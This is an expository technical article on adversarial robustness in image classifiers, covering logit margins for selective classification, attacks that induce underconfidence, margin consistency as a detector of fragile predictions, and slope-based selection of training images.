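If margins rank predictions well, a system can answer when the margin is large and pass the other inputs to a person, which is called selective classification. Its two main measures are coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the margin required for an answer usually lowers both.

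Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, recommend margins over softmax confidence as the score because rescaling the logits can change the order of softmax confidences. Suppose that there are ten classes and two images:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top logit | 2 over all nine others | 1 over one class, at least 10 over the rest |
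| Confidence | 45% | 73% |
| Confidence with all logits multiplied by 4 | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Top-two gap, before and after | 2, then 8 | 1, then 4 |

Using softmax confidence, the system would reject image A first before the rescaling and image B first afterwards. Using the top-two gap, it would reject image B first in both cases. Softmax confidence depends on all the other classes when the scale is small, but almost entirely on the runner-up when the scale is large. Liang, Peng and Sun prove that, as the scale grows, the ranking by softmax confidence approaches the ranking by top-two gap. They prove the same for two other common softmax scores, one of which is entropy.

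Adversarial training shrinks the logits. If we compare a standard and a robust network by softmax confidence, part of any difference in ranking may therefore come from the difference in their logit scales. Using the gap between the two largest logits removes that problem, but operators still need labelled examples to choose a cut-off for each network.

Liang, Peng and Sun also tested a second margin, which divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector before taking the difference. On an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy, they mixed ordinary test images with images of objects outside the 1,000 classes. With softmax scores, the risk rose again at very low coverage, almost to its level with no rejection, so many of the most confident answers were wrong. With either margin, the risk kept falling as coverage fell. The experiment supports margins as a confidence score in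 general, but it did not test them on adversarially trained networks.

Robust networks may have particular trouble with images from outside the known classes. *RobustBench* tested how well the softmax confidence of CIFAR-10 networks detects such images, using three other image collections. The ℓ∞ robust networks were generally worse at this than standard ones, while ℓ2 robust networks were about as good. It is an open question whether the top-two gap would detect these images better.

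Attacks also reduce a robust network's coverage, the share of inputs it can classify at an acceptable risk. Sournac and colleagues measured the highest coverage that kept the risk at 5% under AutoAttack, and for one strong variant of TRADES it was 26%. That network classified about 52% of the attacked images correctly, so an uncertainty score that ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one would have allowed a coverage of about 55%. The actual coverage was less than half of that because too many confident predictions were wrong.

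Language models can also output their confidence in words, which can be compared with the margin. A 2026 study of retrieval found that the logit margin was far more informative than the stated confidence. That supports using a model's scores rather than its stated confidence, but it isn't evidence about adversarial training.

### The cost of too little confidence

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that underconfidence is a fault too. Researchers usually treat overconfidence as the danger, and by that standard lower confidence is an improvement. But underconfidence casts doubt on correct predictions, which leads to unnecessary interventions and the expense of consulting experts. They give the example of a self-driving car that reacts late to a road sign because its classifier isn't confident enough.

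How much harm underconfidence does depends on how a system uses the confidence score. Suppose a system sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a person for review, and the classifier is right 97% of the time when its confidence is 80%. People would then review all of those predictions, although nearly all are correct. The underconfidence would do no harm if the operators had instead used labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below 10%.

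An attacker can also create underconfidence. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack that keeps the prediction correct while making the network as unsure as possible. It searches within the perturbation budget for a change that minimises

(cross-entropy with the correct label) + λ × (cross-entropy with equal probabilities for all classes).

With K classes, the lowest value occurs when the correct class has a probability of (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ). For ten classes and λ = 5, that is 25%, and each of the other classes gets about 8%. The prediction is still right, but the probability margin is only 0.17, so a selective classifier would probably decline to answer. This doesn't count as a successful attack when measuring robust accuracy. A better cut-off wouldn't solve the problem, because the attack lowers the margins of chosen images, which changes the ranking.

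Ordinary underconfidence is easier to correct, because a temperature below 1 raises every confidence. In the *RobustBench* experiments, choosing the best temperature for each network removed much, but not all, of the difference in ECE between robust and standard networks. Choosing the temperature requires labelled data that the network hasn't trained on. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) split the ImageNet validation images in half, calibrated a standard classifier on one half and found that the improvement carried over to the other half.

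For a robust network, the images that the operators use to choose the temperature also matter. The plain adversarially trained network of Sournac and colleagues is right on 85% of clean images and 52% of attacked ones. Its confidence also falls under attack, but not necessarily as much as its accuracy, so a temperature that suits clean images may leave the network overconfident on attacked ones.

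## Can the margin show which predictions an attacker could change?

After adversarial training, a small top-two gap is a good warning sign that an attacker could change a prediction, even though the network's gaps are generally small. Seguin and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images with different top-two gaps. Robust accuracy rose with the gap in their adversarially trained networks but not in their standard ones.

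This is consistent with the finding that robust networks have smaller gaps, because that finding compares different networks, while this one compares images within the same network. Suppose an attack can reduce any gap by up to 30 in a standard network and by up to 2 in a robust one. The attack can then change the robust network's prediction on an image with a gap of 1 but not on an image with a gap of 4, while it can change the standard network's prediction even at a gap of 12.

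The standard networks' result was flat because their robust accuracy was zero on the whole test set, and therefore at every gap. The gaps might still rank a standard network's images by input distance, but detecting this would require an attack budget much smaller than 8/255.

The rise in the robust networks also has two possible sources. Predictions with larger gaps may be harder to change, but they also tend to be correct more often before any attack. Robust accuracy counts images misclassified before the attack as failures, so it would rise with the gap even if the attack did nothing. A cleaner test would measure only whether the attack can change the prediction, right or wrong.

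### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues framed the question this way. Call a prediction fragile at a budget ε if the input distance is at most ε, and stable otherwise. A network is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when g(x₁) ≤ g(x₂),

where d is the input distance and g is the top-two gap. Ranking inputs by gap then gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

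They prove that if a network is margin-consistent, then for every budget a detector can separate the fragile predictions from the stable ones without error by applying a threshold to the gap. The converse also holds, ignoring ties.

For the first half, we can set the threshold to the gap of the fragile image farthest from the boundary. Every other fragile image is at most as far away, so its gap is at most as large. Every stable image is farther away, so its gap is larger.

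One pair of images in the wrong order is enough to show the second half. Suppose image A has a gap of 3 and a distance of 0.02, while image B has a gap of 2 and a distance of 0.05. At a budget of 0.03, only A is fragile, but any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

The theorem covers all budgets at once, which is more than most users need. At a single budget, the order of two fragile images or two stable ones doesn't matter, so a network can be imperfectly consistent and still allow good detection at 8/255.

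### How consistent are real networks?

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They took most from RobustBench and trained a few themselves. They used the FAB attack to estimate the ℓ∞ distance of all 10,000 test images, then compared the distances with the gaps using Kendall's rank correlation. Kendall's correlation is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means that the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs.

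The table shows six of the networks. The AUC is the chance that a random fragile image has a smaller gap than a random stable one. The last column gives the share of stable images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

| Training | Dataset | Rank correlation | AUC at 8/255 | Stable images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.2% |
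| TRADES (18 layers) | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.946 | 30.9% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.930 | 29.8% |
| DyART | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| MMA | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| HAT | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% |

All the networks except DyART and MMA had correlations between 0.68 and 0.85 and wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of stable images. In a set with 5,000 fragile and 5,000 stable images, flagging images by the plain network's gaps would catch 4,750 of the fragile ones and wrongly flag about 1,160 of the stable ones. The gaps are useful for deciding which predictions to check further, but too inaccurate to certify any of them.

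A more robust network doesn't necessarily have a higher correlation. The plain network in the table has a robust accuracy of 36.9%, and another CIFAR-10 network with 67.3% has almost the same correlation. The result also holds for a different norm and a different dataset. The correlations were between 0.66 and 0.80 on ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and between 0.63 and 0.78 on five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images.

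### Why the gap sometimes loses track of distance

In the linear approximation, the distance is the gap divided by the slope. Ranking images by gap gives the same order as ranking them by distance if the slope is about the same for every image, or at least varies less than the gaps do. If three images have gaps of 1, 2 and 4 and slopes of 10, 12 and 15, their distances are 0.10, 0.17 and 0.27, in the same order as the gaps. If the second image's slope were 40 instead, its distance would be 0.05, the smallest of the three.

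Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. As evidence, they measured how far each image's features moved when FAB moved the image to the boundary. This feature distance correlated with both the input distance and the gap.

In the two exceptions, MMA and DyART, the order must change mainly in the earlier layers, between the pixels and the features. Replacing the gap with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART, so the last layer contributes little.

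Both methods train on estimates of the input distance, which may let the slope differ more from image to image than a fixed budget does. Another possible cause is the narrow spread of the margins. Kanai and colleagues found that MMA and MART squeeze the margins of attacked training images into a single sharp peak near zero, and MART has the lowest correlation in the table after the two exceptions. When margins are nearly equal, small differences in slope can reorder the images. Neither explanation is complete, because an MMA network trained against ℓ2 attacks had a correlation of 0.66.

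The features of the two exceptional networks still contain information about distance that the gap does not reflect. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to use the features to predict the input distance. They trained it on 5,000 training images whose distances they had estimated with an attack, and they call its output a pseudo-margin.

| Network | Score | Rank correlation | AUC | Stable images flagged |
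|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Top-two gap | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.1% |
| DyART | Top-two gap | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.0% |

For DyART, the pseudo-margin detects fragile predictions about as well as the gap does in the weakest of the other networks. The pseudo-margin still wrongly flags half the stable images as fragile for MMA.

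*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies margin consistency to microscope slides of lung tumours and gives slides with small margins more weight in training. Its Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation measure agreement between features and logits. This is much weaker evidence than a correlation between pixels and logits, because the last layer computes the logits directly from the features, which builds in some agreement. The correlations don't establish that small margins identify the slides whose diagnosis an attacker could change.

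A Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee consistency either. If the gap can be at most 10 times the distance, images at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 can have gaps of up to 1 and 2. Gaps of 0.9 and 0.3 are within those limits, but they put the images in the wrong order because the closer image has the larger gap.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a similar one-way result for any classifier. If altering an image changes the prediction, the original gap was at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. A larger gap therefore rules out a new prediction, but the prediction may stay the same even when the gap is smaller.

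### Finding the threshold

The right threshold differs between networks. Catching 95% of fragile CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 required a threshold of 1.2 in one network and 11.0 in the plain adversarially trained one. A gap of 5 would look safe in the first network and fragile in the second. Using the gap therefore requires attacking some images first to find the threshold.

A few hundred attacked images are usually enough to estimate a network's robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random sample, chose the gap threshold that best reproduced the sample's robust accuracy, and counted the correctly classified test images with gaps above it. With 300 images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks. The method failed on the MMA and DyART networks, as one would expect.

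Gap sizes can vary a lot between adversarially trained networks. In the network with the threshold of 11.0, only 23.2% of stable images fall below the threshold. At least about 36.9% of all test images are stable, since that is the network's robust accuracy, so at least 28% of test images must have gaps above 11. In the adversarially trained network of Seguin and colleagues, few gaps were above 5 at epoch 40. Both are 18-layer networks for CIFAR-10, so the training settings or stopping point can apparently matter a great deal. Without a standard network trained in the same way as the first, we can't tell whether adversarial training shrank its gaps.

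All these tests used ordinary test images, and images from another source might follow a different pattern. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that very long training could weaken consistency by pulling all the features of a class towards a single point.

### Can a large margin hide a steep slope?

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object to using margins for a related purpose. Adversarial training is expensive because every image needs several attack steps, so some methods attack only part of each batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) favours images near the boundary and gives each one a weight of

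1 / (|m| + c),

where m is the logit margin and c is a small constant. Asante and colleagues argue that this overlooks images with large margins in places where the logits change quickly.

They support the objection with a theorem. However large a margin and however steep a slope one asks for, some classifier has both at the same point, along with a cross-entropy loss as small as one likes. Their proof uses two classes with logits

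z₁ = A − n·t and z₂ = 0,

where t is how far the input has moved from the chosen point in one fixed direction. At that point, t is zero, so the margin is A. The slope is n. Since A and n are separate constants, both can be as large as one likes.

The theorem does not limit the distance to the boundary, which is A/n. If n = 100, the distance is 0.1 for a classifier with A = 10, and 10 for a classifier with A = 1,000. Both have a large margin and a steep slope, but only the first is easy to fool with a small change.

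The theorem also doesn't contradict the correlations in robust networks. It compares a point's margin with its slope, whereas margin consistency compares different points in the same network. The classifier in the proof is perfectly margin-consistent, because its slope is n everywhere and a point with a gap of g is therefore always g/n from the boundary. Consistency can fail only if the slope varies between points. An inconsistent classifier is easy to construct, and the MMA and DyART networks show that training can produce one, but most of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested had slopes even enough for the gap to be informative.

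### Choosing training images by slope

Asante and colleagues propose choosing images by an estimate of the slope. They make an altered copy x′ of each image x, for example by flipping it, shifting it or erasing part of it, and compute

score = ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖₂ / (‖x − x′‖₂ + η),

where z is the vector of logits and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training attacks the images with the highest scores in each batch and uses the rest unaltered.

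If the altered copy lies within the neighbourhood used for the local Lipschitz constant, the score is provably never larger than that constant, so a high score is evidence of a steep slope. But flipping or shifting a photograph usually changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the score describes a much larger neighbourhood than an attacker can reach. The score also ignores the margin. An image with a steep slope and a very large margin can be safer than one with a moderate slope and almost no margin.

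The table gives robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, averaged over three runs. The selective methods attacked 20% of each batch.

| Dataset | All images attacked | Random 20% | Smallest margins favoured | Highest slope scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86% | 91.82% | 91.60% | 93.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 38.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 18.27% |
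| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.81% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 12.90% |

Using slope to choose which images to attack worked better than using margin on every dataset, and better than attacking every image on all but MNIST. Using margin worked no better than choosing at random on three of the four datasets.

But the training runs appear to have been weak. On CIFAR-10, attacking all images during training gave 73.9% clean accuracy and 36.1% robust accuracy. Kanai and colleagues reached 81.6% and 48.0% with a similar 18-layer network, and they measured robustness with AutoAttack, which is a harder test. GAIRAT and similar methods also beat plain adversarial training under PGD but lost their lead under AutoAttack, so the slope score's advantage needs to be tested with AutoAttack too.

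The time savings are also uncertain. On CIFAR-100, selection by slope took 16 minutes and attacking all images took 37. On CIFAR-10, whose training images match CIFAR-100's in number and size, the times were 16 and 19 minutes. The runs that attacked all images may therefore not have been comparable between the two datasets.

Even if slope is a better way to select images for training, the gap could still be a good guide to which test predictions an attacker can easily change. The failures of some reweighting methods suggest that the images most vulnerable to attack aren't necessarily the most useful for training.

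### A detector that combines the gap and the slope

The detector that Zhang and colleagues built relies on a limit on how large the gap can be after a successful attack. Suppose that an attack of size δ changes the prediction from class y to class k. Before the attack, y led k by at least the original gap g(x). Afterwards, k leads y by at least the new gap g(x̂). The difference between the two logits has therefore changed by at least g(x) + g(x̂). If L is the network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, the difference can't change by more than √2·L·δ, so

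g(x̂) ≤ √2·L·δ − g(x).

With L = 10, δ = 0.5 and an original gap of 5, the altered image's gap can be at most about 2.1. A defender doesn't know the original gap, only that it isn't negative, so rejecting every input with a gap of at most √2·L·ε catches every successful attack within the budget ε. Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on a CIFAR-10 network whose design fixes its Lipschitz constant. The rule caught every attack but also rejected 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5.

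For ordinary networks, where L is unknown, they estimate a local value. The simpler of their two detectors works as follows:

1. Attack the input with ten gradient steps inside the budget, stopping if the prediction changes.
2. Compute how far the originally predicted class leads the best other class, before the attack (g) and after it (g′). If the prediction has changed, g′ is zero or negative.
3. Estimate the slope L′ from the fall in the lead, so that √2·L′·ε = g − g′.
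4. Reject the input if g + g′ ≤ √2·L′·ε.

Substituting step 3 into step 4 gives g + g′ ≤ g − g′, which simplifies to g′ ≤ 0. The original gap g cancels out, so the detector rejects an input exactly when its own attack can change the prediction. The second detector also searches for a nearby point with a larger gap. Given the same attacked input, it rejects everything the first one rejects and sometimes a little more.

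A false alarm is therefore nearly always a clean image with a fragile prediction, which Ngnawé and colleagues would count as a correct detection. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the second detector rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images on a standard network and 32.2% after adversarial training, so the training had moved the boundary beyond the attack's reach for most images. The 67.8% it accepted is consistent with the ten ℓ2-trained networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, whose robust accuracy at the same budget was between 66% and 84%.

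Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to larger margins, but the fall is also compatible with smaller logit margins. Doubling all the logits would double both g and g′ without changing any of the simpler detector's decisions, so its false-alarm rate can't measure the size of logit margins.

The same simplification shows that the detector misses an altered image if its ten-step attack doesn't move the image back across the boundary. On the adversarially trained network, the simpler detector missed 8% of successful attacks at a budget of 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also prove that detection is certain when the estimated slope is large enough, but checking this condition requires the original image, which a defender doesn't have.

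The attacker in these tests knows about the detector and tries to make the wrong class's gap as large as possible. No such attack evaded detection on the standard CIFAR-10 network, and at most 2.8% of attempts succeeded on ImageNet. But the size of the gap doesn't affect the simpler detector's decision. A harder test would use an attacker who looks for altered images from which the ten-step search fails, as short PGD attacks often did on networks with masked gradients.
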